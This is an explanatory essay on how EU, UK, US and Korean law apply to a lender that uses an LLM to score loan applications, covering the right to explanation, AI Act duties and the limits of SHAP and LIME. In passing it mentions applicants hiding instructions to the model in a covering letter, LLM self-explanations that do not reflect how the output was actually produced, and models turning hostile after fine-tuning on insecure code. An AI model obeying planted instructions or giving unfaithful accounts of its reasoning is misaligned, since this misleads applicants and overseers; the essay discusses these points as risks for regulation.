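An employee who approves every score wouldn't help the lender much either. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* advises that a nominal review is unlikely to be enough, and that the reviewer needs the information, authority and ability to depart from the system's recommendation. The lender would probably be the "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever determines why and how to process personal data. The lender wrote the instructions and set the threshold of 60, while the LLM's provider only runs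 the model. The duty to explain would then fall on the lender, which knows much less about the network than the provider does.

Regulators can impose large fines under these rules. On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of 824,990,000 euros against Uber. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) puts the fine at almost 2% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. Uber has changed its practices but has appealed, and Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting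 Drivers* (2026) reports that Uber strongly disagrees with the findings and the amount.

The authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition in Article 22 and had told drivers less about its automated decisions than Article 13 requires. The fine therefore concerns whether Uber could automate these decisions and what it had to tell drivers in general, not the quality of any explanation it gave a particular driver. It has nothing to do with LLMs and doesn't determine whether the software counts as an AI system under the AI Act. For the lender, the fine is a reason to check first that one of the three exceptions applies, because even a perfect explanation wouldn't make a prohibited decision lawful.

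### The case of a ten-euro phone contract

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require an organisation to tell people about automated decisions when it collects or obtains their data. The organisation must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the significance and likely consequences for the person. Article 15 entitles people to the same information on request. In the GDPR, only recital 71 mentions an explanation of an individual decision, and recitals aren't binding on their own, so lawyers argued for years about whether people had a right to one.

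The CJEU settled the main question on 27 February 2025 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, usually called the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, whom the Court calls CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. It relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring firm, which rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm refused to provide more information, saying that its method was a trade secret. It had already given CK a score and told her that certain social and demographic data had received "equal weighting". But the score indicated very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the mobile phone operator's refusal to give her a contract.

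An Austrian court ruled for CK in 2019. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the firm had provided nothing new. CK sued again. The second court appointed an expert to work out what the firm had to disclose. According to the expert, this included the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges of data that led to the same value. The firm would also have to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

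The CJEU chose a different standard after comparing the language versions of the GDPR. It found that "meaningful" corresponds to words closer to "useful" in Dutch, "relevant" in Romanian and "significant" in Spanish, while "logic" corresponds to "procedure" in Czech and "principles" in Polish. The Court treated these meanings as complementary and concluded that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the organisation used and how, and it must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

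Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The lender therefore couldn't meet the standard by sending the applicant the model's billions of parameters, even if it had them. The Court derived the standard from the purpose of the right, which is to let people state their point of view and contest the decision. They can't do that without understanding the reasons for it.

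The word "actually" may be the most demanding part of the judgment. Dun & Bradstreet had given CK an explanation that was simple enough to understand, but it seemed to describe a different assessment from the one behind the refusal. The Court held that if there was such a difference, the firm had to explain how it reached the actual result. For an LLM, this means the explanation must be faithful to how the model produced its output. If a lender writes that irregular income led to the refusal, but the model's output in fact depended on the layout of a bank statement, the letter does not describe the procedure actually applied.

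The applicant would still find it hard to discover the mistake. The Austrian court had asked whether people must receive enough information to check that an explanation is accurate. The CJEU replied that people can check their own data under the general right of access. It did not adopt the expert's list or require firms to hand over comparison scores routinely, so the person who receives an explanation may have no way to verify it, even though it has to be true.

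### Different data, different result

The Court also suggested one way to explain a credit profile, which was that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. For the loan, a counterfactual explanation of this kind might be that the lender would have approved the application if income in the two low months had been 800 euros higher.

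Such a statement is simple for a scorecard, where the same data always give the same score, but harder for the lender's LLM. Suppose again that the applicant's file would score 60 or above in seven runs out of ten. Running the model again on the unchanged file would have had a 70% chance of reversing the refusal. With 800 euros more income, the file might pass nine times out of ten. Giving the applicant both rates would be more accurate than saying that the extra income would have led to approval, but the applicant would reasonably ask why the lender refused a file that usually passes.

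The judgment does not cover scores that change between runs. However, the random draws were part of the procedure the lender applied, and they may have determined whether the lender approved the application. An accurate explanation would probably have to mention them.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access whenever it would reveal a business or trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a country can't decide in advance for all cases whether to allow access. An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the judgment, presents this procedure as part of the same right to understand and challenge the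 decision.

This procedure works only if the organisation has the secret information that the court orders it to disclose. Our lender has its system prompt, its threshold, the applicant's file and the one-page recommendation, and it could show them all to a judge. It doesn't have the network's parameters, and depending on the provider it may not have the model's chain of thought either.

A later Austrian ruling limits what people can get through the general right of access. According to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*, the court considered whether the statistical inputs to a credit score are personal data in their own right and found no violation of that right of access. It left open whether a credit agency has to explain such inputs as part of the logic of an automated decision. An applicant who wants to know how a score came about therefore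 has reason to ask for the logic as well as a copy of their data.

### Newer rules on credit and AI

The European consumer credit directive, Directive 2023/2225, covers loans such as this one more specifically, and its rules apply from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can request human intervention when a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. This includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their view and request a review of the assessment and the decision.

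The word "involves" makes this right broader than the one in Article 22 of the GDPR. It would apply even if an employee had seriously considered the 57 before refusing the loan. But the directive protects only consumers, so the self-employed applicant would have to rely on the GDPR if they wanted the 12,000 euros for their business.

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a similar right when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated here either. But Article 86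 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the right, so it adds little for an applicant refused without human involvement.

On the text of the amended *Article 113*, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, although the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many duties for high-risk systems. Article 113 keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date and moves Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, with one small exception, to December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Sources give different impressions of when it starts to apply. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists creditworthiness assessment among the uses for which the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027, while SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns against assuming that every deadline has moved.

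Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the legislature could have postponed Article 86 too. The applicant's reading fits the text of Article 113 better, but a court might take the lender's argument seriously.

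The same regulation amends only the AI Act and two other regulations, on aviation and machinery, so it did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. A separate part of the EU's Digital Omnibus proposals would change Article 22. The Dutch government warned in late 2025 that some of the proposed amendments threatened core principles of data protection. In November 2026, Mills & Reeve still described Article 22 with its original right and three exceptions, which suggests the change had not taken effect.

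### The Dutch regulator's draft

On 21 April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on explaining automated decisions, with comments open until 26 May. According to the programme for CPDP's May workshop, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the final guidance is due later in the year, so details may change. The draft is unusually concrete and deals directly with LLMs, though it does not bind courts.

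Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) summarises the authority's distinction between general and specific explanations. An organisation must always provide the general explanation, usually before it decides. It must cover every category of personal data that the organisation may use and how much each factor counts overall. The organisation gives the specific explanation on request. This must cover the data used as factors in the decision about that person, the essential elements of the algorithm, and the relationship between the data and the result. The essential elements include the weight of each factor in that decision, the steps the algorithm took, and intermediate results such as scores.

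The organisation normally has one month to respond to a request, which it can extend by up to two months if the case is complex. The authority recommends presenting the answer in layers. For our applicant, the first layer would cover the refusal, its consequences, their rights and the data that mattered most. A second would explain the algorithm's part in the decision in more detail.

The authority also wants explanations to be clearly worded. It cites an Amsterdam court that found "may", "could" and "possibly" too unclear. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reports an example from the draft in which a lender tells an applicant that they scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". In the authority's better version, the lender says that it rejected the application and that the amount requested had the greatest influence.

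This advice makes sense when the lender knows which factor had the greatest influence. If the lender doesn't know, definite wording can make an explanation worse. "The amount you requested had the greatest influence" is easier to understand than "the amount you requested may have played a part", but only the second may be true. A lender that uses an LLM may be unable to satisfy both the Amsterdam court and the CJEU.

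The draft arranges models on a scale from insightful to opaque. One of its insightful models predicts the price of a house in Groningen:

price = 100,000 + 5,000 × area in square metres

The model adds 5,000 euros to the price for each extra square metre. It is linear because the price changes in proportion to the area, and monotone because a larger area never lowers the price. It also has very few interacting factors. Large decision trees and regressions with many variables are in the middle of the scale, and an organisation can make them more transparent with extra techniques. These techniques may also partly explain some neural networks. Opaque models are neither linear nor monotone and often have very many inputs. No available technique can recover how those inputs relate to the output.

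The lender's LLM seems to belong at the opaque end. Résumé-screening experiments have shown that a document's layout can change an LLM's scores even when the facts stay the same. A higher income is also not guaranteed to lead to a higher score.

For models in the middle, the authority discusses feature attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each factor contributed, and counterfactual methods, which show what would have led to a different result. Citing a study of whether such methods comply with the GDPR, the authority warns that none yet explains a decision completely enough for a person to check it, so an organisation may have to add information of its own. For opaque models, the authority sees no technique sufficient for automated decisions. An organisation that wants to use such a model has to determine before deployment whether it will be able to explain the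 decisions at all.

The lender can't solve this by asking the LLM why it gave a score of 57. According to the draft, an LLM's account of itself is not a valid explanation under the GDPR, because the model can't evaluate its own parameters or training. In the authority's example, a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and explains that 3 times 3 is 9. This justifies the answer without describing how the model arrived at it. The argument shows that the lender can't simply trust such an account, but only experiments could establish that the account is always false.

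The authority also describes a case from Finland that shows the value of a specific explanation. A man asked why an automated system had refused him a loan, and learned that he would have received it if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish as his first language. This counterfactual about his own case exposed possible discrimination that a general explanation, such as that the lender considers "demographic data", would probably not have revealed.

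### What an explanation has to contain

The following requirements come mainly from the GDPR and the CJEU's judgment, with additions from the other texts where noted.

1. **The decision and its consequences.** The person must learn that the decision was automated, what the result was, and what it means for them.
2. **The personal data used.** This includes data that the organisation produced itself, such as a score.
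3. **The procedure actually applied.** The explanation has to describe the main steps from the data to the result. The Dutch draft expressly includes intermediate scores.
4. **The influence of the data on this result.** The person must be able to understand how the organisation used their data. The Dutch draft also asks for the weight of each factor in the individual decision.
5. **What would have changed the result.** The CJEU accepts this as a possible way to explain a credit profile, but doesn't require it in every case.
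6. **A true account.** Every stated reason must describe the procedure behind this decision, and not merely a plausible one.
7. **Concise and plain language.** A formula or a full technical description isn't enough.
8. **A way to contest the decision.** The person needs to know how to reach a human who can review it. The Dutch draft adds that an organisation must disclose whether it has withheld anything, and why.

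Here is how far the lender could get for the applicant with the score of 57:

| Item | What the lender can provide | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision | Software refused the loan, and no employee read the file | Nothing |
| 2. Data | The covering letter, a year of bank statements, the recommendation and the score | Which of the many entries affected the score |
| 3. Procedure | The LLM produced a score partly by random draws, and the software refused the application because the score was below 60 | How the network got from the file to 57 |
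| 4. Influence | The recommendation mentions irregular income | Whether irregular income lowered the score, and by how much |
| 5. Different result | Scores from new runs with changed bank statements | Separating the effect of the change from the effect of chance |
| 6. Truth | A record of the inputs, settings and output | Whether the stated reason actually moved the score |
| 7. Language | A short letter without jargon | Staying accurate while keeping it simple |
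| 8. Contesting | The name of an employee who can review the file, and a note on what the provider withholds | Giving that employee a better basis for judgement than the same 57 |

The lender can deal with the first item and most of the third right away. Items 4 to 6 depend on whether any method can reliably connect parts of the file to the score. Tech Policy Press's *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* similarly expresses doubt that legal rights to an explanation are enough without reliable evidence that explanations of AI output serve their purpose.

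Item 8 can partly make up for weaknesses in the others. An employee who reads the letter and the statements afresh can give their own reasons for a new decision. That would be a remedy for the applicant, and might be what they want most. But those reasons would explain only the employee's decision, and the lender would still owe an explanation of the first one.

### How much technical detail is enough

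The Dutch draft can be read as a near-ban on using LLMs for fully automated decisions. The Advocate General took a more relaxed view of what the GDPR requires when he advised the CJEU before the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. In his view, which the privacy policy think tank CIPL (2024) highlighted, an organisation doesn't have to disclose technical information, such as details of its algorithms, that the person couldn't understand. The judgment supports this by citing earlier European guidelines, under which organisations should find simple ways to explain the reasons or criteria behind a decision and need not disclose the full algorithm.

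On this view, the law doesn't require a perfect technical reconstruction, and the lender could write a short letter about the factors that mattered most. This seems right about the amount of detail, since nobody needs a list of parameters to contest a refused loan. The CJEU's standard, that a person should understand which data the lender used and how, also sounds less strict than the Dutch authority's concern that people can't fully check the output of existing techniques. The Court thought a counterfactual might be enough for a credit profile, while the authority warns that a counterfactual may need more information alongside it.

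But a short explanation can be as hard to produce as a long one, because the lender can't name the three most important factors without knowing what they were. With a scorecard, it can calculate every factor's contribution and leave out the small ones, but with an LLM it has no complete account to shorten. The relaxed view therefore helps an organisation that understands its system and wants to keep the letter simple, but helps much less if the organisation doesn't know why its system produced the score.

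The CJEU held that the complexity of the operations doesn't relieve an organisation of its duty to explain. The Court wasn't writing about systems that nobody can explain, but it would be strange if they were exempt when merely complicated systems are not. The more natural conclusion is that an organisation that can't explain a system shouldn't let it make decisions on its own. The consumer credit directive and Article 86 of the AI Act also contain no exception for technical difficulty.

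### Rules outside the European Union

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on when organisations may automate decisions. As Mills & Reeve explain, it lets them rely on their legitimate interests, which the EU's Article 22 doesn't allow. Organisations that do so must still tell people about their automated decisions and let them contest the outcome and obtain human review. Our lender might find it easier to justify automation in London than in Vienna, but it would still have to deal with the applicant's questions.

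For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to state the specific principal reasons or tell applicants how to request them. It applies whether a person or software makes the decision. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is explicitly insufficient, so "you scored 57 and needed 60" would not comply.

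In other ways, Regulation B is less demanding than European law. According to its official commentary, a lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It could write only "irregular income". But the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, which relates to item 6 on the list. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, stated in a 2022 circular that lenders can't avoid this duty by using an algorithm too complex to explain. The circular only interprets the regulation, so even if the Bureau withdrew it, lenders would still have to give specific reasons, and Regulation B would still have no exception for opaque models.

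Colorado's SB 26-189 and new rules in California take effect on 1 January 2027. When a business uses an automated system to make a significant decision about someone, including a lending decision, California's privacy regulations will let that person ask about the system's logic and the outcome in their case. However, California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal law on financial privacy, so Regulation B may remain more useful to many people who are refused credit.

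South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers high-impact uses of AI such as loan screening. Operators must have measures for explaining a system's final result and the main criteria behind it, but only as far as this is technically feasible. A Korean lender might therefore meet its duty by telling an applicant that nobody can yet determine why an LLM gave a score of 57. The duty gets weaker as the model gets harder to explain, so a lender that replaced its scorecard with an LLM could end up owing its applicants less of an explanation than before.

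## Statutes and codes on foreseeing and documenting how a system behaves

The right to an explanation helps a loan applicant only after a refusal, but the EU AI Act also creates duties that begin before anyone applies. Providers of high-risk systems must look for foreseeable risks, declare how accurate a system is and keep checking it once it is in use. Some of these duties require providers to predict how a system will behave, and the evidence on forecasting limits what they can truthfully declare.

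### Who has to make the prediction

The lender rents its LLM but is probably a provider as well as a deployer. The definition of a provider in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, covers anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name, including for their own use. The lender combined a model with instructions and a threshold to make a system that judges creditworthiness. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* confirms that one organisation can have both roles. The company that trained the LLM, here called the model provider, has separate duties.

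Articles 9, 12 to 15 and 26 contain most of the lender's duties. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The legislature said it delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time.

A system already in service on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The lender could therefore launch in November 2027 and avoid these duties for a while. But replacing the LLM would probably count as a significant change, and the lender can't keep using a hosted model once the model provider withdraws it.

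### Foreseeable risks and misuse

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires a provider to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The lender therefore has to list false gambling debts as a danger and estimate how often they occur.

The provider must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines by how people or other systems might behave. For example, an employee might use the loan score to set credit-card limits, or an applicant might hide an instruction to the model in the covering letter. Both are easy to foresee, but it is much harder to predict how the model will respond to a hidden instruction, especially if applicants keep changing the wording until something works.

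Article 9 requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" but sets no threshold itself. Suppose the lender decides that at most one file in 1,000 may contain a false gambling debt. The true rate, which the lender doesn't know, is one in 2,000, so the system meets that limit. The lender could show this with 95% confidence by testing about 3,000 files and finding no errors, but the system has only a 22% chance of passing that test.

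A fairer test would use 20,000 files and allow up to 12 errors. The lender's system would pass about 79% of the time, and a system with exactly one error per 1,000 files would pass about 4%. But someone would have to check 20,000 readings, which is half a year's applications. Even then, the result would hold only for a similar mix of applications.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The provider may release the system if the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but the article sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk either.

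### Accuracy that a provider can declare

The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires a system to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to "perform consistently" in that respect throughout its lifecycle. The provider must declare the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. Under *Article 13*, from the same source, the instructions must give the level of accuracy "which can be expected" and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. *Recital 74*, part of the explanatory text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that this information should be "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements".

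"Those respects" are accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so a system could score the same file 57 one day and 61 the next without necessarily breaking the rule, as long as its overall performance stayed the same. But Article 15 also requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" against inconsistencies. The lender should at least find out how many of its refusals a second run would reverse.

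A single accuracy figure for the loan system would be misleading. The lender can declare an error rate for reading statements and a repayment rate for approved loans, but it has no figure for wrongful refusals because nobody finds out whether refused applicants would have repaid.

A truthful declaration about reading bank statements might be: "In March 2027, this version of the system reported a false gambling debt in 10 of 20,000 applications. The rate for similar applications is probably between one in 4,200 and one in 1,100. We haven't tested statements from banks that opened later." This is a forecast, but it includes a date, a range and a description of the inputs. Even OpenAI's replay forecasts, which used its own recent conversations, were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, so an exact rate for next year would imply too much certainty.

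The declaration may also become outdated when the model changes. The Act treats a change as a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't plan for it in the initial assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The lender could plan for new model versions by deciding in advance which tests each one must pass. It would have less control over unannounced changes by the model provider.

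### Interpreting and supervising the output

Article 13 also requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must include information relevant to explaining an output, but only "where applicable". The general transparency requirement has no such exception, so a provider of an opaque system probably couldn't avoid helping deployers interpret its output by arguing that it has no such information to supply.

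For the lender, this could mean telling its staff that a score of 57 does not mean a 57% chance of repayment, and how much scores usually vary when the same file is run again. Testing can supply both facts, which help an employee use the score sensibly but don't give the applicant the explanation they may request under the GDPR or Article 86.

Article 14, on human oversight, partly addresses failures that nobody predicted. As reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's site, it requires that the people overseeing a system be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes the article's aim of reducing risks, in particular those that "persist despite the application of other requirements".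 In National Law Review's reading, a merely formal review isn't enough, as under the GDPR.

An employee who reviews 20 loan files a day would see a false gambling debt about once every 100 working days, and would notice it only if they compared the recommendation with the bank statements. The lender therefore can't claim that human oversight will catch these errors just because an employee looks at every file. To make that claim truthfully, the lender would have to add known errors to some files and measure how many the employee finds.

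### Logs and monitoring

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* states that high-risk systems must allow "automatic recording of events (logs)". The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring by the provider, and let the deployer monitor the system's operation. Explaining a decision to the person affected isn't among these purposes. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the EU AI Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A log could therefore reveal a rising error rate but lack the data a lender needs to reconstruct a single loan refusal.

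The 2026 amendment left Article 26 unchanged, so the wording in the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) still applies. Deployers must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law requires. Six months may be far too short for a dispute. The CJEU gave its judgment in the Dun & Bradstreet case more than five years after the first Austrian court ruled for the customer.

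Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can find out when it needs correcting. The Commission must publish guidance by 2 September 2027, including a voluntary template for monitoring plans. Like Article 86, Article 72 is outside the postponed sections, so the same dispute could arise over whether it already applies to credit systems.

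Monitoring fits the forecasting evidence best of all these duties, because it lets a provider replace an uncertain forecast with a measurement. But the provider has to measure a random sample, because complaints would reveal only a few of the errors.

### What the model provider owes

Articles 53 and 55 apply to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies can build into their systems. The duties in these articles began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply.

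Article 53 requires the model provider to document how it trained and tested the model, including the results of its evaluations. On request, the provider must give this documentation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, and to national authorities. Companies that build on the model receive a different set of documents, which must give them a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations and help them comply with the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, input formats and training data, but not error rates or evaluation results. The lender may therefore know less about the model's test results than the regulator, even though the lender must declare the loan system's accuracy.

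Signatories to the Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, promise to answer requests from companies that build on their models for information needed to understand the model or comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. They also promise to keep earlier versions of their documentation for 10 years after a model's release. The lender could ask whether the model provider knows of errors in reading bank statements, but the Code doesn't require the provider to run a new test for such errors.

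Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, a category that by default includes models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to provoke failures, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Code's safety chapter concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Signatories are also asked to estimate when they will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk. A provider can follow the whole chapter without testing whether its model produces a false gambling debt, because that isn't a systemic risk.

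The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The lender can complain to the AI Office if the model provider withholds information it owes. According to the 2026 amendment, following the Code gives a provider no presumption of conformity with the Act, although a provider can rely on an adequate code to demonstrate compliance.

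### Who holds which record

Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), observe that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies that connect their software to an AI service often record what they send and receive, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or thresholds behind a particular result. For the refused loan, the records would probably be distributed like this:

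| Record | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|
| Covering letter and bank statements | The lender |
| System prompt and threshold of 60 | The lender, if it saved the versions used that day |
| Recommendation and score of 57 | The lender |
| Exact model version and server software | The model provider; the lender may know only the model's name |
| Any hidden instructions added to the lender's request | The model provider |
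| Full chain of thought | The model provider, if it kept it; the lender may have a summary |
| Size of the batch in which the file ran | The model provider, if it recorded this |
| Random draws that produced the text | Probably nobody |
| The network's parameters | The model provider |
| Results of tests on the model | The model provider, and regulators on request |

Article 26 doesn't require the lender to keep records it never controlled, and Article 53 covers documentation of the model in general, so it doesn't require the model provider to keep a record of this request. The chain of thought behind the 57 could disappear within weeks without either company breaking those two articles, though the lender would still owe the applicant an explanation.

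The lender's best remedy is probably its contract. Under the amended Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Breaches can lead to fines. The lender could ask for a fixed model version, notice of changes and a stored record of each request. The duty to make this agreement starts in December 2027, and a small lender may have little bargaining power until then. The agreement only has to reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so it can't oblige a supplier to provide an explanation that no known method can produce.

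Regulators have a similar problem because the AI Office supervises the model while national authorities supervise the lender's system. Under Article 75, a national authority that can't finish an investigation without information about the model can ask the AI Office to obtain it. The Act gives the applicant no equivalent right against the model provider.

### Two readings of "foreseeable"

On one reading, the Act requires providers to forecast how their systems will behave. A provider has to estimate the probability of harm, choose thresholds before testing and declare the accuracy users can expect. If the system fails much more often than declared, the provider has forecast badly, even if its paperwork is complete.

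On the other reading, the Act demands a documented process of testing and correction. Article 9 describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process" under which monitoring can reveal further risks. Once revealed, a risk is "known" and the provider must address it. The 2026 amendment lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the rules address, so the legislature evidently didn't expect perfect forecasts. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from Fraunhofer FOKUS, follows this approach by checking whether the provider has documented error rates and limits and completed robustness tests.

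The process reading fits Article 9 better, but it doesn't fully cover Articles 13 and 15, because a provider could document every step and still declare an accuracy that its tests don't support. Those two articles seem to require providers to forecast rates and state the limits of the forecast honestly, but nothing in them requires a forecast of each output. No court has yet applied them to a credit system, so this remains an interpretation.

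A separate rule in the amendment shows how legislators can make foreseeability easier to test. From 2 December 2026, it bans the sale of AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent if this is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the safeguards are inadequate. A regulator can try to reproduce such an image with ordinary requests, which is harder to do for a failure that depends on a bank redesigning its statements next year.

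Published research also changes what a provider can reasonably foresee. In 2025, experts were highly surprised that training a model on insecure code could make it hostile on unrelated subjects. A lender that fine-tuned a model in 2024 could plausibly say that nobody would have tested for this, but that defence would be much harder to make for a lender fine-tuning a model now.

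## Tests of explanations built from inputs, outputs and the model's own account

The lender can't look inside the model it rents, but it can change an applicant's file, see what happens to the score, and ask the model for its reasons. Feature attribution, counterfactual explanations and the model's own account of its reasons need only this access. The Dutch data protection authority considers none of these three kinds of explanation sufficient for an opaque model, and experiments show where each one fails.

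### Dividing up a score

The best-known attribution method, SHAP, borrows a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its members:

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here N is the set of all n factors, and S is any group of them that leaves out factor i. The value v(S) is the average score when the factors in S keep the applicant's values and the rest take values from other people's files. The formula calculates how much the average score changes when factor i is added to each possible group, then takes a weighted average of those changes.

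Suppose that only two factors matter, two months of low income and a high rent, and that the score doesn't vary between runs:

| File | Score |
|---|---|
| Steady income, ordinary rent | 75 |
| Two low months, ordinary rent | 71 |
| Steady income, high rent | 73 |
| Two low months, high rent (the applicant) | 57 |

With two factors, both weights are ½. The low months' share is ½ · [(71 − 75) + (57 − 73)] = −10, and the rent's share is ½ · [(73 − 75) + (57 − 71)] = −8. Together they account for the 18-point drop from 75 to 57. The low months alone would lower the score by 4 points, and the rent alone by 2. The combination removes another 12, which the formula splits equally.

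The applicant could easily misread these shares. A share of −10 suggests that a steady income would have raised the score to 67, but the table gives 73. With 20 factors there are also about a million combinations to score, so the software usually estimates the shares from a sample of them.

LIME, another common method, asks how the model behaves close to this particular file. It makes many slightly altered versions of the file, for instance by deleting words from the letter, and gets a score for each. It then fits a simple linear formula to those scores, giving more weight to the versions that are closest to the original:

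minimise over w: Σ_z π(z) · [ f(z) − w_0 − Σ_i w_i z_i ]²

In this formula, f(z) is the model's score for version z, π(z) is the weight of that version, and z_i is 1 if the version keeps factor i and 0 if it doesn't. The fitted numbers w_i are the explanation. (In practice, LIME also adds a penalty that keeps them small.)

If LIME weights all four files in the table equally, it produces −10 and −8, the same as SHAP. If it gives almost no weight to the file that differs from the applicant's in both respects, it produces −16 and −14. Both results are arithmetically correct, but SHAP averages over all combinations, while a narrow LIME fit estimates the effect of changing one thing. A lender that reports only "low income: −10" or "low income: −16" has chosen between these measures without telling the applicant.

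### Why a share doesn't predict the effect of a change

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorems cover every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the score being explained and the average score. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate contribution from each factor, each factor's share depends only on its own contribution. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks.

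A small example shows the reason. Suppose the score depends only on monthly income. By completeness, the whole difference from the average must then go to income. If the average score is 65 and the applicant has 57, the share of income is −8, whatever the model does at slightly different incomes:

| Monthly income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,900 euros | 56 | 58 |
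| 2,000 euros (the applicant) | 57 | 57 |
| 2,100 euros | 58 | 56 |

If the two models agree at all other incomes and have the same average, the applicant receives the same explanation from both. But earning 100 euros more would help under model A and hurt under model B.

The theorem limits any rule that uses the shares to decide which kind a model is. If the rule correctly identifies every model of one kind at least 90% of the time, it must misidentify some model of the other kind at least 90% of the time. Guessing without the shares would do just as well. The theorem holds when the model can take on a wide enough variety of shapes, as neural networks of reasonable size can.

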